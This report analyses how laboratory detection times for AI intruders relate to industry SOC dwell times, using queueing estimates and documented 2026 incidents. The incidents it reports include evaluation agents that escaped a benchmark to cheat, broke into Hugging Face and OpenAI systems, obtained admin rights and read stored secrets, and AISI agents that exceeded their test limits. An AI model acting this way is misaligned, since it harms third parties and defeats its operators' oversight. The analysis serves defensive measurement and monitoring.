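Detection time can depend heavily on the end point chosen, as it did in one of the attacks at the supercomputing centre. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. The detection time was therefore 2 minutes if measured to the first alert, or 3 hours 29 minutes, about 100 times as long, if measured to recognition.

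This SOC operated around the clock, and the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine at the centre set off 0.14 in a four-hour period. Yang and colleagues don't say why it took so long to recognise the attack, but fewer analysts were on duty at that hour.

Two-thirds of the successful attacks at the centre over 20 years that had usable dates were discovered on the day they began. So the delays in a busy SOC don't always add up to days.

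### The queue

Queueing theory gives the average time an alert waits for an analyst. Let λ be the number of alerts that arrive per day, μ the number that the SOC can handle per day, and ρ = λ/μ the share of its capacity in use. In the simplest model, the mean wait in days is

ρ / (μ − λ)

The model assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single analyst position, staffed day and night, takes alerts in order of arrival. The wait ends when the analyst opens the alert, so it excludes the time spent reading it.

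The table uses a capacity of 320 alerts a day, which is realistic. SANS (2025), a security training institute, found in its yearly survey that a typical SOC has ten full-time staff. If they work 40 hours a week, spend ten minutes on each alert and do nothing else, they can handle about 340 alerts a day.

| Alerts per day (λ) | Capacity in use (ρ) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50% | 4.5 minutes |
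| 240 | 75% | 13.5 minutes |
| 300 | 94% | 68 minutes |
| 316 | 99% | 5.9 hours |

As alerts increase, the wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because a SOC with little spare capacity can't catch up after a busy hour. Going from 160 alerts to 300 nearly doubles the work but makes the wait 15 times longer. A SOC with ten analysts and the median load of 100 alerts should have almost no queue, but many SOCs have fewer analysts.

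If every alert took exactly the same time to handle, the waits would be half as long. If several analysts shared the queue with the same total capacity, the waits would be slightly shorter. They would be longer if alerts came in bursts, as real alerts do. The supercomputing centre's daily alert volume peaked in early 2022, when attackers and the centre's own contractors were scanning for a newly published software flaw.

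When more alerts arrive than the SOC can handle, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. If 300 alerts arrive each day and analysts handle only 250, the backlog after 20 days is 1,000 alerts. An alert that arrives then will wait four days if the analysts take the oldest first.

SOCs generally prevent this by leaving alerts unread. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a vendor-sponsored SANS paper, reports that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes. It also reports that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. An unread alert has no waiting time to average, so it should be grouped with the undetected runs in a laboratory's results.

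#### What priority changes

Analysts usually read the most serious alerts first. Suppose 30 of the 300 daily alerts are high-priority, and an analyst who finishes an alert always takes a high-priority one next if any are waiting. With a capacity of 320 alerts a day, high-priority alerts wait less than 5 minutes on average and the others about 75 minutes. The average over all alerts is still 68 minutes.

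Priority matters even more in an overloaded SOC. If analysts handle 250 of 300 alerts, they still get to all 30 high-priority ones promptly, and the 50 left in the backlog are all lower priority. Analysts may find an intruder within minutes if its activity looks serious, but alerts about routine-looking activity may stay in the backlog indefinitely. Knowing what priority the intruder's first alerts would have received is therefore more useful than knowing the average wait.

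### Nights and weekends

If analysts work from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, the SOC is empty for four nights of 14 hours and a weekend of 62 hours. An alert that arrives during one of these gaps waits, on average, half the length of the gap. The mean wait for an alert at a random moment of the 168-hour week is therefore

(4 × 14 × 7 + 62 × 31) / 168 = 13.8 hours

The median wait is only 6.8 hours, because 30% of alerts arrive while somebody is at work and the weekend makes just a minority of waits very long.

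The calculation also assumes that analysts read every alert as soon as it arrives, which they can't do if nobody works at weekends. If 300 alerts arrive each day, a team that works from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays and handles 50 an hour has capacity for 2,500 a week, more than the 2,100 that arrive. But even if the team clears its queue by Friday evening, 775 alerts will be waiting at 08:00 on Monday, and it will need until 18:00 on Wednesday to catch up.

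Intruders don't choose their timing at random either. In Sophos's latest cases, they deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours, which make up about 70% of the week. If first alerts had the same timing and were spread evenly over the unstaffed hours, the mean wait would rise from 13.8 hours to about 17. But deploying ransomware is one of the last steps in an attack, so the first alert may have come days earlier.

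Sophos's data on when attacks start are more relevant to the first alert. In those data, 37% of attacks began between 23:00 and 03:00, a sixth of the day. On most weeknights, an alert from that period would wait five to nine hours for a team that starts at 08:00.

Night staff shorten these delays but may not remove them. At the supercomputing centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, yet discoveries peaked between 08:00 and 10:00. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers deliberately chose to start outside working hours, and suggest that some may work in other time zones.

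### Real alerts that analysts dismiss

An analyst may open a true alert and close it as false. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed alarms from a real SOC to 12 of its employees and asked whether each alarm indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases, but this figure covers both true and false alarms, so they didn't necessarily dismiss 17% of the true ones. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

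When analysts dismiss a true alert, they don't discover the intruder until they recognise a later alert. Suppose they dismiss a share d of true alerts, and an intruder sets off one every 12 hours. The mean extra delay is then d/(1 − d) × 12 hours. If they dismiss four in five, they discover the intruder on the fifth alert on average, 48 hours after the first.

Individual cases vary widely around that average. One time in five, the analysts recognise the first alert without delay. About one time in nine, they dismiss ten in a row, which delays them by at least five days.

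The interval between alerts matters as much as the share dismissed. The attack on the database server set off an alert about every 11 seconds. At that rate, dismissing four in five alerts would delay recognition by less than a minute. A fast, noisy AI intrusion agent might resemble this attack more than an attack that sets off two alerts a day.

The calculation assumes that analysts judge each alert independently of earlier ones. If they have already decided that a certain kind of alert is harmless, they will probably dismiss the next one too. They may also change the detection rule to stop it firing on that activity, a permanent change that *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes from triage. In either case, the delay could be far longer than 48 hours. Li and colleagues found that some alerts recurred for more than seven days, and took this as a strong sign that nobody had correctly identified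 or closed the intruder's way in.

The 68-minute queue, the 13.8-hour wait for staff and the 48 hours from dismissals add up to about 63 hours, or 2.6 days. This total assumes a pessimistic dismissal rate but is still far below Mandiant's 14-day median. Unless a queue is overloaded or analysts keep dismissing the same alert, a two-week delay probably has other causes too, such as a long pause before the intruder became active or a network that raised no alert.

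### Gaps in monitoring

An intruder on a computer without security software sets off no EDR alert there. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its latest cases. A case may involve one forgotten server or hundreds of machines, so this figure doesn't show what share of computers were unprotected. These organisations had all suffered an attack serious enough to investigate, so the share among organisations in general may be lower.

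Missing logs make it harder to recognise an intrusion even after an alert. Sophos says logs are most often missing because they were unavailable, and less often because they were kept for too short a time. Large companies with good data systems have the problem too. Li and colleagues found missing log data in 11.4% of cases at the internet company they studied. Analysts there tried to work around the gaps, for example by inferring a missing step from the commands that other programs had run.

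Gaps in monitoring can also cause wrong dismissals. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of using a language model for triage. When the model searched for activity around a true alert and found no records, four of the five dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place or that nobody kept the log. A person can easily make the same mistake.

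Security practitioners and leaders disagree about whether staffing or monitoring is the bigger problem. In the 2026 SANS survey, practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge (14%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Among leaders, 24% named a lack of visibility across the whole organisation, more than named staffing (SANS, 2026). These percentages reflect opinions and can't be converted into hours of delay.

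### What a laboratory leaves out

A cyber range removes most of these delays. It usually has sensors on every important machine, few or no ordinary users, and no backlog of alerts. Its defender expects an attack and has no other work. Because there is so little legitimate activity, most suspicious activity comes from the attacker, and the defender has little reason to dismiss it.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials of an AI defender on a small simulated company network. The defender began investigating only after the system had found evidence of an attack, and it had a file listing the services that were normal on that network. It contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others, the system rejected the defender's report because it wasn't in the required format, and in the last the defender chose not to act.

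The trials didn't measure how often the defender would block harmless activity. Such blocking could be a serious problem on a real network, where a software update can look like an intruder's remote connection and a scheduled backup can look like data theft. A company might make the defender wait for human approval, and the laboratory result would then no longer describe its response time.

Researchers can add some of the work that laboratory tests leave out. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method of injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC's alerts, in which one set-up shows analysts more irrelevant alerts than another. It scores the accuracy of the analysts' reports, but a laboratory could use the same design to measure how much longer analysts take to recognise an attack when they see more irrelevant alerts.

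#### What real defenders have and laboratories may lack

A laboratory can also make detection look slower than it would be in a good SOC. Many ranges use standard detection rules, whereas a SOC adjusts its rules to its own network and to past attacks. At the supercomputing centre, an intruder once used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off a network alert. The SOC then wrote rules to detect mining, and a later alert revealed someone mining Bitcoin from an internal account.

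Ordinary users produce false alarms, but they also notice intruders. Network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre between 2018 and 2022. Owners or users of the affected accounts discovered two of those four, and other people or tools found the rest. A range without users or outside contacts lacks this means of detection.

Some analysts also search for intruders without waiting for an alert, which the industry calls threat hunting. Of the 20 analysts that Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, 14 agreed that people can find anomalies that automated systems miss, and 11 said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition instead of alerts. Analysts can also use reports about other organisations' intrusions, known as threat intelligence, to decide where to look. An AI defender that has only an alert feed and a six-hour session may miss an intruder that a team of these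 analysts would find.

Adding a real SOC's delays to a laboratory detection time gives a reasonable estimate of dwell time only if the SOC would have noticed the intrusion through the same alert. If a user or an outside warning would have revealed the intrusion sooner, the estimate is too long.

### How AI triage changes the delays

AI is shortening real queues, but the evidence for how much is uneven. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC, and 72% of those reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter. These are customers' estimates in a survey by a company that sells the technology. The same survey found that 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Surveys also disagree about how widespread AI is, partly because the answer depends on what counts as use. Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey*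 (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into defined workflows.

Li and colleagues provide better data, though they were testing their own system and some of them work for the technology company Tencent. Their AI investigator, SherAgent, traces an alert back to the intruder's way in. With the best model, it took about three minutes per case, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for an analyst. Staff confirmed over 96% of the 980 results they checked. In a separate comparison on harder cases, SherAgent succeeded in 92%. Five of the ten practitioners surveyed said it saved them more than ten minutes per investigation.

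These success rates are for finding the source of an attack, not for deciding whether an alert is real. The trial also gives a reason to distrust AI tools' own reports of success. The SOC's previous AI tool had reported a high success rate, but a manual audit found that only 64.7% of its investigations had succeeded.

Tsegai and colleagues tested how well AI systems triage alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, and gave the systems 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Five common approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

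These AI systems can shorten or lengthen recognition time. Suppose a SOC receives 300 alerts a day and can handle 320. If an AI system passes on the same share of alerts as in the test, the wait in the analysts' queue falls from 68 minutes to about a minute with any of these systems. But wrongly dismissed alerts also delay recognition, and the table gives that delay for an intruder who sets off an alert every 12 hours.

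| System in the test | True alerts missed | Mean extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned system | 3.1% | 23 minutes |
| Best common approach | 40.4% | 8 hours |
| Worst common approach | 70.2% | 28 hours |

If analysts would have recognised every true alert, the redesigned system saves about 45 minutes overall, while the best of the common approaches adds about seven hours. AI compares better if the analysts also dismiss true alerts, or if they would never have read half of them.

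The test was also easier than a real queue in two ways. Nearly all of the attack alerts (220 of 225) came from scanning of web servers, so it provides little evidence about alerts from later in an intrusion. Attacks also caused 18% of the alerts in the test, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing centre. The published results imply the redesigned system passed on about 1% of the harmless alerts. That rate would produce roughly 150 false alarms a day for nine people at the centre, where about 13,800 daily alerts remained after automatic blocking.

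Faster triage also doesn't help if the next step needs a person who isn't there. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, found that defensive agents often need human approval to act, more so than offensive ones. An AI system may finish investigating at 23:03, three minutes after the alert, but if only the morning shift can approve disconnecting a server, the intruder still has until 08:00.

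## Checking against real intrusions by AI agents

In the best-documented intrusion by AI agents so far, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face's monitoring software seems to have detected the intrusion within hours, but its staff stopped the agents about two days later. An alert left waiting over a weekend probably explains much of the delay. Cases like this provide dwell times for the kind of intruder that laboratories test, and a few include enough detail to work out both a laboratory-style and an industry-style time for the same intrusion.

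### When the Hugging Face intrusion began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws, when some of the agents got out of their test environment and looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (all times in this case are in UTC).

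Hatagale points out in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents spent only about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face, so the full period is not the dwell time. Before that, they were working from a system that another company's customer had left open. The table shows how the length of the intrusion depends on the event chosen as its start. The first time listed comes from Hugging Face's timeline, and the others come from OpenAI's August technical report.

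| Possible start | Time | Until the last action on 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded action, outside Hugging Face | 9 July, 02:28 | 4.5 days |
| Agent finds login tokens of 14 Hugging Face users | 10 July, 09:41 | 3.2 days |
| Hugging Face's systems first disclose internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 2.4 days |
| Agent first runs a command on those systems | 11 July, 16:07 | 1.9 days |

The third row best matches the start of dwell time. The tokens belonged to users of a public website and didn't give access to the company's internal network. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also date the attack on Hugging Face from 11 July. On behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, they spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

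Press timelines can suggest an earlier start. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, lists 9 July as the day the models began the attack. That date is reasonable for the whole campaign, but counting from it would give four days instead of two.

Investigators could also have made a much larger error by counting from an earlier incident. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face's public platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. If investigators had treated the two as one intrusion, they would have calculated a dwell time of 48 days.

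The evidence for this case is unusually good because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs and OpenAI had records of the runs, but the accounts still differ by hours on some steps. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first commands on the outside system at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI lists the first at 08:30. This doesn't change the dwell time at Hugging Face, but investigators with ordinary logs could easily misdate the first access by that much.

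### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". The disclosure came out on Thursday 16 July, which suggests that staff recognised the intrusion on or after Monday the 13th. They can't have recognised it later than 14:14 that day, because noze reports that the last action came after the security team had cut network access. The industry-style dwell time was therefore between 43 and 58 hours, which a firm that subtracts dates would record as two days.

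Hugging Face's alerts fired before people acted. The company uses a language model to triage its telemetry and credits this system with flagging the compromise. The secondary accounts disagree about what went wrong next. noze reports that several tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Hatagale reports that the system combined them but gave the resulting alert too low a priority to page the on-call staff, which fits the company's disclosure better. Both accounts agree that the priority was too low, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

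The time of the first alert is unknown. The only clue is a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the first alert came exactly two days before the last action, it came at 14:14 on Saturday 11 July, 9.6 hours after the first disclosure of internal data and about two hours before the agents first ran a command.

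On this reading, the laboratory-style time is about 10 hours and the industry-style time is 4.5 to 6 times as long. But "two days" is rounded. If the true interval was between 1.5 and 2.5 days, the alert could have come any time between the first disclosure and 02:14 on Sunday, almost 22 hours later.

The weekend could account for most of the gap. A team that starts work at 08:00 on Monday would see an alert raised at 14:14 on Saturday nearly 42 hours late. Adding the 9.6 hours before the alert gives 51 hours, which is in the middle of the range for the dwell time. Hugging Face hasn't published its analysts' shifts, so the match is only suggestive.

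The two days the Journal reported could also mean that staff recognised the intrusion on Saturday and then fought it until Monday. In that case the dwell time was about 10 hours, the two clocks agree, and the two days are the time staff took to contain the intrusion. The disclosure's phrase "earlier this week" and the failure to page anyone are both evidence against this reading.

A laboratory could also have measured a longer detection time than the industry dwell time. In the defended runs with imitated hacking groups, the clock started at the agent's first action, even if the agent was still outside the network. Under that rule, the clock here would start at 02:28 on 9 July, about 60 hours before the alert, which is longer than the dwell time.

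#### Actions and runs instead of hours

Hatagale suggests counting the actions an agent takes before an alert, as well as the hours that pass. noze gives the number of recorded actions for each day, and these add up to the 17,613 in Hugging Face's interactive replay of the incident.

| Day | Actions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 4,914 |
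| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 12,591 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 16,483 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 17,613 |

On Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. If staff first acted on Monday, 94% of the recorded actions had already happened. A human intruder noticed after two days might have left far less to investigate.

Treating this as one intrusion also hides how many agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack, each in its own run of the benchmark, and that activity wound down after many of those runs ended on Sunday 12 July. A laboratory that stops the clock only when a person recognises the attack would have to record the runs that ended that day as undetected, although Hugging Face discovered the intrusion as a whole on Monday.

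### OpenAI's own network

The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, and the alerts for these intrusions have better timestamps. The agents already had permission to run on OpenAI's machines, so the equivalent of a first compromise is the first time they gained access they weren't meant to have.

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on an internal server that supplies software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them not to stop it because they saw no need. The server failed under the agents' activity late on 4 July. On 5 July another alert fired, and at 19:50 responders opened a security incident and found the administrator-level compromise.

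OpenAI gives only the date of the first alert, so the detection time measured to that alert was between 4 and 28 hours. The dwell time to the declared incident was 216 hours, or nine days, which is 8 to 57 times as long. Hugging Face's staff had apparently seen their alert too late, but OpenAI's staff saw theirs promptly and misjudged it. They knew that a test was under way, which gave them an innocent explanation for what they found.

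The gap is wider if the count starts on 26 May, when agents first used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some disallowed internet access at around that time, and OpenAI opened an incident 40 days after 26 May.

OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. The next alert that OpenAI lists came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Almost the whole delay came before the alert, so this time it makes little difference whether detection is timed to the alert or to the response.

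One of the most serious steps came during the five and a half hours after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI's event list puts this at 14:43, before anyone stopped the runs. A laboratory that stopped timing at 12:03 would have recorded a detection before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its July statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agents before the two companies made contact about them. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, this external notification would have ended the dwell time after nine days.

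OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion in hindsight. Only an agent's operator can do this kind of monitoring, since a victim can't read an intruder's reasoning.

### AISI's evaluation

In the AISI incident the same month, almost no time passed between alert and recognition. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the agents' unsanctioned actions to between 25 and 28 July. An alert came on the morning of Tuesday the 28th, and the evaluation team began reviewing the activity within minutes.

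The alert came between two and three and a half days after the first action, or three days after it if we simply subtract the dates. AISI attributes the delay to its monitoring, which was general-purpose and not built to watch an evaluation as it ran. More analysts at the weekend wouldn't have helped, because they would have had no alert to investigate.

These three days are how long AISI took to notice that its own agents, which it had given access to its machines and the internet, were misbehaving. They are therefore not a victim's dwell time. Agents stepped outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 such actions in total, and their most serious attempts against outsiders failed. In one of those attempts, the human maintainer of a software project spotted a malicious change and refused it, so there was no intrusion to time.

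### Cases without a known dwell time

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems too. Calculating a dwell time for any of these incidents requires the date the model first got in and the date somebody noticed. The date of public disclosure can't replace either. Hugging Face announced its intrusion three days after the agents' last action, and OpenAI announced its role eight days after it.

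The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is different because people used the AI deliberately. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the misuse of its service in mid-September 2025 and notified affected organisations. A model provider can therefore be a source of external notification, but only if the attacker uses a model on the provider's servers rather than running an open-weight model privately.

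| Case | First access | First alert | Recognition | Containment | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Unknown, perhaps 11 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | 13 July | The victim |
| OpenAI, June | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July, 19:50 | 5 July, but agents returned | The victim, which was running the agents |
| OpenAI, July | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, by 17:37 | From 19 July, 17:37 | The victim, which was running the agents |
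| AISI | 25 July (first unsanctioned action) | 28 July, morning | Minutes later | Within an hour of the alert | AISI, which was running the agents |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta and Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | Unknown for the victims | Apparently the model's provider |

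In every dated case, the victim noticed the intrusion. In the undated cases, it is unknown whether the victims would have noticed without a warning.

### Why these cases can't give a median

The dated cases show that the two times can differ widely for a single AI intrusion. The longer time was 8 to 57 times the shorter in OpenAI's network in June, and probably about five times at Hugging Face. In the other two cases, the alert and recognition came so close together that it hardly matters which is used. No single factor would convert laboratory detection times into dwell times for all four cases.

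The median dwell time for AI intruders depends on which cases are counted. In whole days, Hugging Face (2), AISI (3) and OpenAI in June (9) give a median of 3 days, the same as Sophos's. Counting OpenAI's July intrusion (11 days) as a separate case raises the median to 6. Then leaving out AISI, because its agents were not intruders in its network, raises it to 9, which is Mandiant's median for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves. All three choices are defensible, so any match with an industry figure is a coincidence.

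Even a perfectly random sample of this size would say little. The median of all AI intrusions falls outside the range of a random sample only if every case is above it or every case is below it. For n independent cases, the chance that the range contains the median is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This is 75% for three cases and 88% for four. Passing 95% takes six cases, and the range could still be very wide.

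But these cases aren't independent or random. The intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI resulted from the same benchmark and involved the same unreleased model. All the dated cases come from tests whose operators kept detailed records and then published what had happened, and criminal groups do neither. The sample is also too recent to include an agent that has been hiding for a year.

The agents' aims probably affected the times too. They were trying to pass a benchmark, so they had no reason to encrypt files or send a ransom note. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Journal that the intruder was searching through cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. An extortionist using the same agents might have announced the attack on Saturday night, which would have made the dwell time less than a day.

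### AI intruders in the 2025 industry data

Mandiant and Sophos saw almost no autonomous AI intrusions in the cases behind their 2026 reports. Sophos's single verified use of generative AI was the deepfake video, which didn't lead to an investigation. The 14-day and 3-day medians therefore describe human intruders, some of whom may have used AI for parts of the work.

Most of the known cases are too recent to appear in the industry data. Mandiant's data end in December 2025 and Sophos's in October, months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The espionage campaign falls within both periods, but its few successful break-ins could hardly have changed a median based on at least 400 intrusions, even if Mandiant had investigated every break-in.

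The firms may have missed some AI intruders, because logs record what an intruder did but not always who or what did it. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent from its behaviour, but when the company published its first disclosure, it still didn't know which model the agent was using. An agent that worked more slowly, or alone, might look like a person in the logs.

A laboratory detection time and one of the 2026 medians therefore differ in the type of intruder as well as in how the time is measured. Mandiant's next yearly report should cover 2026, but only the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a competitor of Mandiant, so the report may omit even this well-documented case.

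## Making and wording a comparison

It is best to choose the industry figure first. Someone who chooses it after seeing the laboratory result can pick whichever median makes that result look most striking. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the industry subgroup that best matches the test. For a monitored cyber range, that means organisations whose systems somebody was already watching, intrusions they discovered themselves, and no ransomware. The nearest recent figure is Sophos's 2-day median for MDR customers. It includes ransomware cases, but a year earlier the median for MDR cases without ransomware was 1 day, so leaving them out might not change it much.
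2. Restate the laboratory figure as the time from the agent's foothold to the first alert. If the published clock started or stopped at other events, the laboratory's logs should contain the right ones.
3. Add a low and a high estimate for each interval that the test left out, such as the wait in a queue, the wait for staff to arrive and the delay from wrongly dismissed alerts.
4. Give the number of undetected runs and say how long they lasted.
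5. Say which parts of the laboratory result have no industry equivalent.

### A worked case

In the ten company-network runs by Balassone and colleagues, the AI defenders noticed the agent seven times, after a median of 35 minutes, which is a realistic starting figure. Those times weren't measured from foothold to first alert, so suppose that a laboratory repeats the runs, measures that interval, and again gets a median of 35 minutes.

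If the SOC always has staff on duty and uses half its capacity, the alert waits 4.5 minutes on average, and an analyst opens it after about 40 minutes. If the staff work only weekday office hours, the average wait is 13.8 hours. If they also dismiss four in five true alerts, and the agent sets off one every 12 hours, that adds another 48 hours, for a total of 62.4 hours, or 2.6 days.

The dismissal rate matters most, and assuming that analysts dismiss four in five true alerts is pessimistic. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate alerts, says experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of true alerts, although it attributes this figure only to "SOC operational data". The AI system in the test did better, missing 14 of 475 true cases. The table shows the worked case if analysts dismiss none, 15% or 80% of true alerts.

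| Staffing | True alerts dismissed | Time added to the 35 minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on duty | None | 4.5 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Always on duty | 15% | 2.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Weekday office hours | 15% | 15.9 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Always on duty | 80% | 48.1 hours | 2.0 days |
| Weekday office hours | 80% | 61.8 hours | 2.6 days |

The rows with staff always on duty suit a comparison with Sophos's MDR customers. The estimates in those rows run from 40 minutes to 2.0 days, and Sophos's median is at the upper end. This doesn't confirm the 80% dismissal rate, because the intruders in Sophos's cases may have paused for a day before doing anything that set off an alert.

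The 2.6-day figure adds two mean delays to a median detection time, so it is also not a median. Under the same assumptions, the median total would be about 2 days.

The assumed delays make up 99% of the range's upper end of 2.6 days, so that figure contains almost no information about the agent. For example, ranking the three undetected runs as the slowest raises the laboratory median from 35 minutes to about 85 and the lower end of the range from 40 minutes to 90, but the upper end is still 2.6 days.

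Those three runs are also the main part of the result with no industry equivalent. They produced no alert for a queue to delay, and the range had no users, police or ransom notes that might have revealed the agent later. The outcome of the attack doesn't carry over to industry either. Balassone and colleagues call detection time "a poor predictor of outcome", and found that it mattered more whether the defender had changed the preset passwords on its security tools before the attack. For tests on ranges with no defenders, such as AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the procedure ends at the second step because there is no alert to time.

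### Human attackers on the same range

A stronger design replaces the industry figure with detection times for human operators who attack the same range as the agent, with the same goal, starting point and monitoring. If the median first alert comes after 50 minutes for the humans and 35 minutes for the agent, the agent's median is 15 minutes earlier.

In a real organisation with a 2-day dwell time, this test covers only the first 50 minutes. The remaining 47 hours and 10 minutes consist of queues, absent staff, dismissed alerts and the intruder's own pauses. If these are the same for both attackers, the agent's dwell time is 47 hours and 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes shorter than the humans'. The agent's time in the test was 70% of the humans' time, but applying that percentage to the full 2 days gives 1.4 days, a reduction of 14.4 hours, which exaggerates the difference 58 times.

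The later delays may differ between humans and agents, which could make the difference much larger than 15 minutes. Suppose analysts dismiss four in five true alerts, and that the agent sets off one alert an hour while a human operator sets off one every 12 hours. Dismissals then delay recognition by 4 hours on average for the agent and 48 hours for the human, so staff recognise the agent about 44 hours sooner. The agent's first alert might also have a higher priority and skip most of the queue. But if the agent sets off many copies of an alert that analysts already consider harmless, the extra alerts may not speed up recognition. A laboratory should therefore record the time, type and priority of every alert in each run, so it can estimate the later delays separately for humans and agents.

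Keeping the monitoring the same for humans and agents is difficult. The security product that Prinos and Brush tested changed its behaviour within days. A laboratory that tested all the humans in May and all the agents in June could mistake such a change for a difference between the attackers, so it should alternate human and agent tests. The product's automatic response also restricted essentially one user account, the one where the attacking software gained its foothold, and did not restrict the other accounts the software used. Humans and agents should therefore start from the same account.

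Detection times can also depend on how fast the intruder works. If a human operator does a quarter as much in an hour as the agent, the human may trigger the first alert later only because of that slower pace. Reporting the number of actions before the first alert, as well as the minutes, would show whether the agent was more conspicuous or just faster.

Human runs are expensive, and each needs a new participant because anyone who has attacked a range before already knows it. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours' work. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, their group of cooperating agents, cost about $18 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for reliable statistical tests.

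The human baselines that exist tend to measure success rather than detection. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a product page from SpecterOps, which helped build AISI's Zero Energy range, advertises comparisons with human completion rates. A completion rate is the share of people who reach the goal, whether or not they are detected.

### Replaying recorded intrusions

A laboratory without human attackers can instead feed the logs of an earlier human intrusion into the monitoring it uses for the agent. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) tested several detectors on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include activity by a red team, a group acting as intruders. It analyzed the records by user-day, meaning one user's activity on one day. Of 13,102 user-days, 60 included red-team activity.

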